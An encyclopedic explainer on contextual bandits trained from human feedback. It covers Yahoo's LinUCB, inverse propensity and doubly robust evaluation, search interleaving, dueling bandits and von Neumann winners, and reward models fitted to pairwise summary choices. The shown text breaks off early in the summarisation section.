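# Human feedback as a training signal for contextual bandits: learning reward functions from preferences in deployed systems

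## What a contextual bandit is and how human feedback enters it

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly receives information about a situation, chooses one of several actions, and observes the result of only that action. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to find the one that pays best while losing money on the others. In the contextual version, the gambler gets a piece of information before each pull, and the odds depend on it. A website that picks a headline, an advertisement or a chatbot's answer for each visitor faces the same problem, because it records only how the visitor reacted to the item shown.

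In many deployed systems, the outcome is a human reaction, such as a click, a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two options. The learning algorithm needs a numerical reward, so someone has to decide how to convert these reactions into numbers. The algorithm then learns to increase that reward, whatever it measures. The central question for these systems is what happens when a reward learned from people's reactions in the moment differs from what they want on reflection. Bandit theory can't answer this question because it takes the reward as given.

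### The protocol, policies and regret

Take a website that has to put one news article at the top of its front page. Each visit is one round:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives. This is everything the site knows before it acts, such as the reader's location and reading history and the list of available articles.
2. The site selects an action $a_t$, one article from the list.
3. The site observes a reward $r_t$, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

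In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a general service that Microsoft built for problems of this form, and contrast these problems with ordinary supervised learning. After an image classifier guesses "dog", it receives the true label, which can be used to score every guess it could have made. But when a reader clicks on the sports article, the site doesn't learn how the politics article would have done. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback, and it causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

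A policy $\pi$ is a rule, often random in part, that maps a context to an action. Its value $V(\pi)$ is the average reward it would earn. With clicks as the reward, the value is simply the click-through rate. Regret is the reward lost by not having followed the best policy from the start. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over $T$ rounds as

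$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected reward for the reader in round $t$. If the best choices would bring 25 clicks per hundred readers and the site gets 20, regret grows by five clicks per hundred readers. A good algorithm drives the average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, towards zero.

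Regret depends on which policy counts as the best. In a companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) measures regret against the best policy in a chosen set, which is a less demanding standard if the set is small. Either way, regret is measured in reward. If the reward is clicks, zero regret means that a site has collected as many clicks as it could, but it doesn't show whether readers were glad they clicked.

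### Today's action and tomorrow's context

The protocol assumes that the article the site shows today does not change who visits tomorrow or what they like. In their paper on offline evaluation, Li and colleagues assume more strictly that each round's context and the payoffs of all the articles are drawn together from one fixed distribution, independently of other rounds. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) allows any sequence of contexts that does not react to the algorithm, and requires only that the link from context and action to reward stay the same. Under this looser assumption, the readership may change from week to week, as long as the site's choices do not cause the change.

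Reinforcement learning in general does not make this assumption. In the wider framework that Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's action helps determine what it observes next, and a policy's value is the sum of rewards over the whole sequence. The learner therefore has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit for a current reward. A bandit learner does not have this problem, which is a large part of its appeal to engineers. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) describes the contextual bandit as a model of "myopic" decision making that is very widely used for recommendation.

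The assumption is doubtful for real users. *Policy Gradients for Contextual Recommendations* (2018) argues that people's behaviour in a recommender system depends heavily on the items they viewed in earlier rounds. The approximation may do little harm for a front page with new headlines every hour, but it is much less safe for chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, whose users come back and may change in response to what they read.

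### Why the learner has to explore

Suppose the site shows articles A and B to two readers each, and gets one click for A and none for B. The estimated click rates are 50% and 0%. If the site now always shows the article with the higher estimate, it will never show B again, even if B is the better article. A's estimate will fall as more readers ignore it, but the one recorded click keeps it above zero. More data does not help, because all of it is about A. Agarwal and colleagues saw this problem in the systems that theirs replaced on content sites, which did not explore and could not evaluate the articles they did not pick.

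The solution is exploration, which means sometimes showing an article that looks worse in order to learn about it. Exploration loses some clicks now but gains clicks later, and the hard part is learning without giving up too many.

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the site shows the article with the highest estimate, and with probability $\epsilon$ it shows one at random. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are ten articles, every article is shown to at least 1% of readers. The method is crude, since an article that has failed with ten thousand readers gets the same share of the random traffic as one added this morning.

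Upper confidence bounds steer the exploration. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. One standard version, in the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, selects

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left(\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_t(a)}}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the estimated click rate of article $a$ and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the site has shown it. After 1,000 rounds, an article with an estimate of 20% from 900 showings scores about 0.32, and one with an estimate of 10% from 100 showings scores about 0.47. The site shows the second article, and the bonus shrinks as the evidence comes in. For bandits without contexts, algorithms of this family have a total regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate.

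Thompson sampling explores randomly, and it explores more when it is less certain. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, such as how much a reader likes each kind of article. In each round it draws one sample from that distribution, acts as though the sample were true, and updates the distribution with the result. The choice of articles varies a lot while the distribution is wide and becomes more consistent as it narrows. There is no exploration bonus to tune. For yes-or-no feedback such as clicks, the exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so the Stanford slides use a Gaussian approximation.

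### An early large application: Yahoo's front page

Yahoo's "Today Module", the most prominent panel on one of the most visited pages on the internet, highlighted one article at a time from a small pool that human editors regularly updated. Li and colleagues treated the choice of article as a contextual bandit problem. They reduced more than a thousand facts about each reader, including age bracket, gender, location and past behaviour on Yahoo's sites, to six numbers. Five measured how closely the reader resembled each of five clusters of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant.

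Their algorithm, LinUCB, extends upper confidence bounds to contexts. It assumes that an article's expected click rate is a linear function of the reader's features, $x^\top\theta_a$, and fits the coefficients $\theta_a$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps them small. The bonus is $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$, where the matrix $A_a$ accumulates the features of readers who have already received article $a$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the algorithm explores. The bonus is therefore large for a reader unlike those who have already seen the article, even if the article is old.

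The main result was a 12.5% lift in clicks over an epsilon-greedy algorithm that used no information about the reader, measured on recorded traffic rather than in a live test. In May 2009 Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random subset of its visitors. Li and colleagues tuned the algorithms on one day of this log, about 4.7 million events, and then ran each algorithm once on a week of about 36 million events. To replay the log, the algorithm picks an article for each recorded visit. If the pick matches the article the visitor saw, the visit counts and the algorithm learns from whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise the procedure skips the visit. Because Yahoo chose the logged articles uniformly at random, the visits that count are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have met live, but with $K$ articles in the pool only one visit in $K$ counts. In the companion paper, Li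 and colleagues compared replay with live tests of several algorithms on Yahoo's page and found the offline figures accurate.

The headline figure combines two gains, one from using context and one from exploring carefully, which the detailed results separate. Li and colleagues imagined a site that explores on a small part of its traffic and serves everyone else the current best guess. On the best-guess traffic, epsilon-greedy with the same reader features achieved a lift of 10.8% over the baseline, close to LinUCB's 12.5%, so most of the improvement there came from using context. On the exploring traffic, LinUCB gained 24.2%, while epsilon-greedy with features fell 1.2% below the baseline. Careful exploration mainly reduced the performance lost while exploring, but it also made learning faster. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares information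 between articles beat the baseline by 20.1% on the best-guess traffic.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

Few sites will show random articles to millions of people for the sake of clean data. Their logs come from a policy that favours some articles for some readers, and a plain average over such a log misleads. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this. It requires the site to record, for every round, the context, the action, the reward and the propensity $p_t$, which is the probability with which the system chose the action it took. The estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ (taken here, for simplicity, to pick one definite article in each context) is

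$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,r_t}{p_t}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the logged article is the one that $\pi$ would have shown, and 0 otherwise. To see why the division by $p_t$ is right, fix a context and let $\bar r$ be the average reward of $\pi$'s article there. With probability $p$ the old system showed that article, and the term in the sum is then $\bar r/p$ on average. With probability $1-p$ it showed something else, and the term is zero. The expected term is

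$$p\cdot\frac{\bar r}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = \bar r.$$

The propensity cancels, and averaging over contexts gives the true value of $\pi$. *Taming the Monster* (2014) also describes the method as assigning every action a fictitious reward in each round, which is $r/p$ for the action the system took and zero for the rest. The rewards assigned in any single round are badly wrong, but their errors cancel on average.

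An invented example shows the size of the correction. A site has 1,000 readers in two groups of 500, and two articles. Its operators believe that article B suits group 2, so they show B to 90% of that group and 10% of group 1. Everyone else gets article A.

| Article | Group | Readers who saw it | Propensity | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
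| B | 2 | 450 | 0.9 | 45 | 50 |
| A | 1 | 450 | 0.9 | 90 | 100 |
| A | 2 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

The raw click rate of B is 65 out of 500, or 13%. The corrected value of always showing B is (20/0.1 + 45/0.9)/1000 = 25%, which matches the average of B's click rates in the two equal-sized groups, 40% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. The raw rate was too low because 90% of the readers who saw B were in group 2. For article A, the raw rate and the corrected value are both 20%, so B ranks below A on raw click rate but above it after correction. The same log can also be used to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. Showing B to group 1 and A to group 2 would have a value of (200 + 100)/1000 = 30%.

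This works only if the old system had some chance of choosing each relevant action. If it had never shown B to group 1, no weighting could have recovered the 40%. Exploration by upper confidence bounds causes a related problem. The algorithm's history determines its choice, so the article it shows has a propensity of one and all the others have zero.

Another problem is that small propensities make the estimate sensitive to individual clicks. In the example, one extra click on B moves the estimate by one percentage point in group 1 and by about a tenth of a point in group 2. At a propensity of 0.01, a single click would move it by ten points. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compare this approach with the direct method, which fits a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log and averages its predictions for the new policy's actions. The direct method's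 estimates vary less, but they can be biased. Because the model is fitted without regard to the new policy, it may be accurate for the actions the old policy favoured and poor for the ones the new policy chooses.

Their doubly robust estimator uses the reward model as a baseline and corrects it, with inverse propensity weights, wherever the log holds a matching action:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\hat r(x_t,\pi(x_t)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,(r_t-\hat r(x_t,a_t))}{p_t}\right].$$

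The doubly robust estimator's bias depends on the product of the reward model's error and the relative error in the propensities, so it is zero if either error is zero. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by revealing the result of only one randomly chosen guess per example. With the propensities known exactly, inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method, with a linear reward model, had a much larger bias.

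In production, logging the data correctly is harder than the calculations. Agarwal and colleagues found that logs often held the wrong action. On MSN, for example, editors sometimes locked an article in place for breaking news, and a typical system would record the editors' choice without the algorithm's. Rewards also arrive after different delays, so a system can start to favour clickbait, which gets clicks quickly, before slower rewards come in. Their service records the propensity when it makes each decision and delays all data by the same fixed time. They estimate that, with good logging, comparing a billion policies takes only as much data as 21 conventional A/B tests, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. In live use, the service increased clicks on content sites by 25–30% according to the paper's abstract, but the introduction reports gains of 14–25%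 in clicks or revenue.

### How a human reaction becomes a reward

Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a like or a choice between two options. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone infers a judgement, such as a click or time spent on a page. A bandit algorithm can receive either kind in several ways.

The most direct way to use human feedback is to treat the user's reaction as the reward. At Yahoo, a click counts as a reward of 1. In a technical-support assistant that Agarwal and colleagues describe, the reward is negative when the user asks for a human. This approach leaves all the judgement to the engineer who defines the reward, and Agarwal and colleagues list choosing the reward metric among the common difficulties of real applications. With proper logs, a team can at least test a different reward on old data, provided they measured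 the quantity it depends on at the time.

People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one. A dueling bandit learns only which of two actions a person preferred, not how good either was, so both may have been poor. When the comparisons come from a mixed crowd, there may be no best option. In an example from Stanford's slides, three groups of pizza eaters have rankings that make pepperoni beat mushroom, mushroom beat Hawaiian, and Hawaiian beat pepperoni, each by a majority. Inverse propensity scoring also works with comparisons. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to logged rankings, with a reward of 1 when the system and the human placed the same option first.

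Feedback can also be used to train a reward model, a function that scores any action in any context, including actions that no person has judged. With a chatbot, the prompt is the context and the candidate responses are the actions. If the data are pairwise choices, the scores are usually related to them by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores. Like the reward model in Dudík and colleagues' direct method, a model trained this way is least reliable for actions unlike those in its data, and a policy optimised for high scores may well move towards such actions.

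Finally, a designer can treat all of a user's reactions as evidence of a latent reward, the user's satisfaction, which the system never observes directly. A click may reflect interest or a misleading headline, so no single reaction is equated with the reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* uses this approach to infer the reward from clicks, likes and dislikes, and a standard contextual bandit algorithm then chooses the action.

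### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have dealt with the same difficulty for longer. A revealed preference is inferred from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that someone who picks one option over another prefers it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, trace the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper on the theory of consumer behaviour. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. For this concept, Ashton and Franklin cite a 1988 introduction by Kroes and Sheldon in a transport economics journal.

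Answers to questions and observed behaviour are both flawed evidence of what people want. People may misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Observing behaviour avoids the need to ask, but people do not always act rationally, and they can choose only from the options they are shown. A reader may click a headline only because the others shown were duller.

These terms do not correspond exactly to explicit and implicit feedback. A click is both implicit feedback and a revealed preference. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but it rates one item just after the person sees it, which is much narrower than saying what they want from the service. A choice between two summaries is explicit feedback by the definition above, but an economist could also call it a revealed preference.

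The introduction to Li and colleagues' paper on Yahoo gives the goal as long-term user satisfaction, but a few paragraphs later the formal problem is to maximise total clicks. Clicks may have been a reasonable stand-in for satisfaction when choosing among headlines that editors had already vetted, but the log didn't record whether readers regretted clicking.

Such a log leaves out what Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Their example is a person who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. They propose that recommender systems check their inferences with the user. A system that has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals could ask whether the user recognises that taste, and treat the viewing as an anomaly if the user says no. They concede that this would not end manipulation, because a system could try to change the meta-preferences too.

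## Search rankings compared through users' clicks

People click more often on search results near the top of a list, whether or not those results are more relevant. A search engine that counted every click as a reward of 1 would therefore learn partly from its own earlier ranking decisions. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in a study first published in 2005, tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, so a click on its own is poor evidence that a result is good. Clicks were more reliable as evidence of which of two results a person preferred. For example, someone who skips the first result and clicks the second has probably looked at the first and found it less promising.

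Interleaving extends this idea from single results to whole rankings. Each user sees one list that mixes results from two rankings, and the clicks indicate which ranking the user prefers. In bandit terms, the context is the query and any information the engine has about the user, and an action is a ranking of the results.

### How interleaving works

The most common version is team-draft interleaving, named after the way two captains pick players for their teams. It has four steps:

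1. The engine tosses a coin to decide which ranking contributes first.
2. It adds that ranking's highest result to the list, followed by the highest result from the other ranking that is not already there. It records which ranking supplied each result.
3. It repeats the first two steps, always skipping results already in the list, until the page is full.
4. Each click earns one credit for the ranking that supplied the result. The ranking with more credits wins the query, and equal credits make a tie.

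Suppose someone searches a library of scientific papers. Ranking A would show papers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and ranking B would show papers 2, 5, 1 and 6. B wins the first coin toss, so the engine adds paper 2 for B and then paper 1 for A. A wins the second toss. Papers 1 and 2 are already in the list, so the engine adds paper 3 for A and then paper 5 for B.

| Position | Result | Supplied by | Clicked |
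|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper 2 | B | Yes |
| 2 | Paper 1 | A | No |
| 3 | Paper 3 | A | Yes |
| 4 | Paper 5 | B | Yes |

B wins this query by two credits to one. Over many queries, the coin tosses give each ranking the higher position equally often, so users' habit of clicking near the top favours neither. Each person also sees results from both rankings, whereas an ordinary A/B test shows each ranking to a separate group of users. In an A/B test, differences in how much people click can hide a small difference between the rankings.

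A single query is weak evidence, so the engine counts wins over many queries. Suppose B wins 430 queries, A wins 370, and 200 are ties. A sign test leaves out the ties and gives the probability that 800 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 430 to 370, which is about 4%. This is some evidence for B, but it isn't conclusive.

The rule for crediting clicks can bias the comparison. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) notes that an older method, balanced interleaving, can give biased results when two rankings are almost identical except for a slight shift. Balanced interleaving credits each click to the ranking that placed the clicked result higher. Suppose A shows results w, x, y and z, and B shows x, y, z and w. B places three of the four results higher, so a user who clicked one result at random would favour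 B three times out of four. Team-draft interleaving avoids the problem in this example because each ranking supplies two of the four results. Another solution keeps balanced interleaving but weights the credits by inverse propensities, the correction that the previous section applied to logged clicks.

### A test with a known answer

Testing whether interleaving works requires two rankings whose relative quality is already known. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, created such rankings on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, by deliberately worsening the existing ranking. In one series, they first removed the extra weight the engine gave to some parts of a document's record, and then shuffled the top results at random. In the other, they swapped two, and then four, of the top five results with lower-ranked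 ones. Each series had three rankings in a known order of quality, including the original, which gave six pairs to compare across the two series.

Radlinski and colleagues first tried eight absolute measures of user behaviour, with each user seeing only one of the rankings. The measures included the number of clicks, how often people rephrased their query, and how often they left without clicking anything. A measure that reflected quality should have moved in the expected direction each time the ranking got worse, but none of the eight did so reliably with the traffic available. The researchers then ran two forms of interleaving on the same search engine, and both gave accurate and consistent results.

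The result depends partly on sample size. ArXiv's search engine had far fewer users than a commercial one, and with enough traffic some of the absolute measures might have detected the difference. The experiment also used artificially damaged rankings. It shows that users' clicks can reveal when results have been shuffled, but detecting this is easier than choosing between two competently designed rankings. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis to data from two major commercial search engines.

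### The dueling bandit

An engineer can use interleaving to find out which of two rankings users prefer. With thousands of possible rankings, the engineer also needs a way to choose which two to compare next, and each comparison with a bad ranking shows bad results to a real user. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) treats this as a dueling bandit problem, in which the learner chooses the two rankings to compare in each round.

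When there are few rankings to compare, a table of win probabilities describes the whole problem. Each entry in the invented table below is the share of comparisons that the row's ranking wins against the column's. The learner starts without these numbers and has to estimate them from individual wins and losses.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
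| C | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The usual definition of regret needs a numerical reward for each action, which a dueling bandit never receives. Yue and Joachims define regret by comparisons instead. Let $\varepsilon(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$, minus one half. If the learner compares $a_t$ with $b_t$ in round $t$, and $a^*$ is the best action, then the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\varepsilon(a^*,a_t)+\varepsilon(a^*,b_t)\big].$$

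A is the best action here. A round that compares B with C adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the regret, and a round that compares A with B adds 0.2. The learner may choose the same action twice, so once it has enough evidence that A is best, it can show A's results alone and add no regret. Even if all three rankings are poor, the learner can stop adding regret by settling on the least bad one.

Comparisons are also useful outside search. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* recommends them where a reward has no natural scale or is hard to measure, such as the taste of food. For translations, however, there is evidence that ratings can be more reliable than comparisons.

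Yue and Joachims propose dueling bandit gradient descent, which searches a continuous range of rankings. The engine ranks documents by a weighted sum of their features, such as how often the query's words appear in the title. For each query, it changes all the weights slightly in a random direction and compares the new ranking with the current one. If the new ranking wins, the engine moves its weights a small step in that direction. Otherwise it keeps them the same. Yue and Joachims prove that total regret over $T$ queries grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the bound on average regret falls tenfold when $T$ rises by a factor of 10,000. The proof assumes that each ranking has a hidden utility, that utility has a single peak across the range of rankings, and that the difference in utility between two rankings determines the chance that one beats the other.

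The experiments used simulated users and data from a real web search engine, with 1,000 training queries and about 50 documents per query, each labeled for relevance from 0 to 4. Simulated users chose between two rankings at random, but were more likely to choose the one with the higher NDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. When each update used 100 queries, the final NDCG on the training queries ranged from 0.557 to 0.595, depending on the step sizes. The simulation is a fair test of the learning rule, but it can't show that clicks reflect quality, because the simulated preferences came from the relevance labels.

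### When no ranking beats all the others

Suppose one entry in the table changes, so that 60% of users prefer C to A. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A. This is a cycle like the one among the pizza eaters in the previous section. The regret formula no longer works, because there is no best action $a^*$ to compare with.

A Condorcet winner is an action that beats every other action. Action A was the Condorcet winner in the original table, but the changed table has none. Most earlier work on dueling bandits assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) reject this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and cite evidence that problems without one arise regularly in practice.

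Another candidate is the Borda winner, the action with the highest probability of beating an opponent chosen uniformly at random. One always exists, although actions can tie. In the changed table it is A, which wins 70% of comparisons against B and 40% against C, an average of 55%. But the result depends on which actions are in the table. If an engineer enters C twice under different names, A is compared with C more often, so its average drops to 50% while B's rises to 57%. B becomes the Borda winner, although the rankings and users' opinions are the same. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a large set of policies may contain many duplicates.

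They propose a von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of actions that has at least a 50% chance of beating any single action. In the example, the mixture shows A to 40% of users, B to 20% and C to 40%.

| Ranking | Average win rate against the others | The same, with C entered twice | Share in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 57% | 20% |
| C | 45% | 47% | 40% |

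The mixture's chance of beating B is 0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 50%, and the same calculation gives 50% against A and C. Adding a second copy of C makes no difference, because C's 40% can be split between the two copies.

The name "von Neumann winner" comes from game theory. In the game, two players each secretly choose a ranking, and users decide which one wins. Because the game is symmetric, neither player has a built-in advantage, and von Neumann's minmax theorem guarantees that some random strategy at least breaks even against every opponent. That strategy is a von Neumann winner, so every table of win probabilities has one. If the table has a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner is the strategy that always shows that ranking.

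The drawback of this guarantee is that the engine treats users differently for reasons unrelated to their needs. A comparison also records which ranking users prefer, but not how strongly, so ranking A still wins if 51% of users slightly prefer it and the other 49% find it useless.

### Adding contexts without a reward function

Some cycles disappear when the engine has more information about its users. If a restaurant could tell which of the three groups each pizza eater belonged to, it could give each group its favourite, and no other policy would beat that one. Dudík and colleagues therefore add context to the dueling bandit and look for a good policy instead of the single good action sought in earlier work.

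Their method treats each policy as one entry in a much larger table. To compare two policies $\pi$ and $\rho$, they draw a context $x$ at random, let each policy choose an action, and run a duel between the two actions. The corresponding entry is

$$M(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\pi(x),\rho(x))\big],$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ wins the duel minus the probability that $b$ wins. A von Neumann winner for this table is a random mixture of policies that beats or ties every policy in the set. Dudík and colleagues do not assume that actions have scores or that preferences are transitive, meaning that if users prefer A to B and B to C they also prefer A to C. For their main results, they assume only that contexts and preferences come from a fixed distribution.

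The difficulty is the size of the table. A policy can choose any of ten rankings for each type of query, so with twenty types of query there are already $10^{20}$ policies.

Their first algorithm, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of an existing bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy sees the context and chooses an action. The copy whose action wins the duel receives a reward of +1 and the other receives −1, so two ordinary learners that each want a numerical reward can learn from comparisons alone. With $K$ actions and a set of $|\Pi|$ policies, the regret over $T$ rounds is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

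$$\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

The guarantee depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, which is about 46 for $10^{20}$ policies, so the algorithm can learn from a manageable number of comparisons. It holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. But the algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, so it would have to store $10^{20}$ weights, which no computer can do.

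The other two algorithms avoid listing the policies. They start with a period of pure exploration, in which the engine compares pairs of actions chosen uniformly at random. Inverse propensity scoring, with a propensity of $1/K^2$ for each ordered pair, then estimates how any two policies would fare against each other. The algorithms repeatedly call a classification oracle, a routine that takes the loss of each action in each recorded context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Dudík and colleagues hope that ordinary classification software can serve as the oracle.

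Both algorithms find a mixture within $\varepsilon$ of a von Neumann winner, but the bounds on computation are still high. SparringFPL needs on the order of $(K^6/\varepsilon^4)\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ oracle calls, and ProjectedGD needs on the order of $K^8/\varepsilon^4$. With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $10^{20}$ policies, that is roughly 500 billion calls for SparringFPL and a trillion for ProjectedGD, ignoring constant factors. These are worst-case bounds, and a real problem may need far fewer calls. The separate exploration period also makes regret grow like $T^{2/3}$ rather than $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000.

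Later work eased these difficulties by making stronger assumptions. According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), Saha and Krishnamurthy found an efficient and statistically optimal algorithm in 2022 for cases where a known class of functions can describe the win probabilities. Much recent research, including this paper, again assumes that each action has a hidden score. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning directly from rewards. The assumption also rules out cycles, since the action with the highest score beats all those with lower scores.

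### Asking for a comparison

Search engine users compare rankings through their clicks without knowing it. In her doctoral thesis at Caltech, Ellen Novoseller studied a system that asks users to compare options directly. It adjusts a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Its gait depends on settings such as step length, and no sensor measures how comfortable a gait feels. The wearer tries different gaits, says which one they prefer, and can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. The algorithm assumes that each gait has a hidden utility for that wearer and uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose the next gaits to try. In trials with able-bodied volunteers, it consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. The wearer has felt both gaits before answering, whereas a person searching clicks on a result before reading it. However, a short trial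 can't show which gait would be more comfortable after a whole day.

### Interleaving in 2025 and 2026

Search companies value interleaving mainly for its sensitivity, or ability to detect a difference with little traffic. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* (2022) reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests, based on ten experiments. Airbnb particularly needs sensitive tests because people rarely book accommodation and often take a long time to decide. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* reports gains of up to 100-fold, depending on the method and the measure. Airbnb uses these quick comparisons to select the most promising rankings for a conventional A/B test.

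Smaller services use the technique too. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes its use on GESIS Search, a search service for social scientists that recommends similar datasets to people viewing a dataset. The researchers used team-draft interleaving to compare five recommender systems in all ten possible pairs. Running ten tests increases the risk of finding a false winner by chance, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction with an overall significance level of 1%. Under this correction, the clearest of the ten results counts as significant only if a result that strong would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The invented 430–370 result above would fall far short of this threshold.

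Engineers can add the method to an existing search engine without building much. Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* pages include a short team-draft program that credits Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims. *A/B testing with team draft interleaving* (2025), a practitioners' guide from OpenSource Connections, mentions another advantage, that no group of users has to put up with a bad new ranking alone. In all these uses, people choose which rankings to compare and what to do with the result, whereas a dueling bandit would automate both decisions.

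### What a click comparison cannot show

Interleaving removes the advantage of a higher position, but not that of a more attractive caption, the title and short summary that people see before they click. Yue, Patel and Roehrig studied this effect on Google's search engine in *Beyond position bias* and found substantial evidence that attractive titles draw extra clicks. Greg Linden (2010) explains in *Google on presentation bias in search* that the researchers changed which words appeared in bold in the titles and summaries, kept the linked pages the same, and measured how the click rates changed.

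When a search engine merges two rankings into one list, each result keeps its caption, so a ranking that favours pages with eye-catching titles can win a comparison without being more useful. More traffic would only make the wrong result look more certain. Hofmann, Behr and Radlinski (2012), in *On caption bias in interleaving experiments*, modelled how captions affect clicks and gave less weight to clicks that the captions could explain. The correction had little effect on most of the real comparisons they examined, but in one case it removed an apparent preference between the rankings. That suggests the problem is usually modest when engineers compare rankings built for relevance. It could be much larger for a system that has learned to win click comparisons, because it can do so by choosing results with attractive captions.

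Interleaving also can't measure a ranking's long-term effects. Everyone in the test sees results from both rankings, so if a user returns more or less often the following month, the change can't be attributed to either one. Measuring that effect requires a slower A/B test, in which each user sees only one ranking for weeks, and a measure of success other than clicks.

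## Summaries trained on a reward model fitted to pairwise choices

A program that writes text has too many possible outputs for people to compare them all. The usual solution is to fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs, then use it to score the rest. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model in place of human judges.

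### One post, one summary, one score

Stiennon and colleagues began with about 123,000 posts whose authors had added short summaries of their own. The training had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model to imitate the authors' summaries. This produced the starting policy.
2. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, and chose the better summary. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons.
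3. The researchers trained a second model to predict the choices. It takes a post and a summary and outputs one number.
4. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its summaries earned higher numbers. The algorithm they used, PPO, limits how much the policy changes at each update.

In bandit terms, the post is the context, the complete summary is the action and the reward model's score is the reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PPO treats each token as a separate step. But the reward model scores only finished summaries, and no new information arrives while the language model is writing, so the score depends only on the post and the finished text. The summary also doesn't affect which post comes next. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat the training of InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, as a contextual bandit for similar reasons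 in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

The reward model can score any number of summaries of the same post, so the problem of partial feedback lies in the human data instead, where labellers see only a tiny fraction of the possible summaries.

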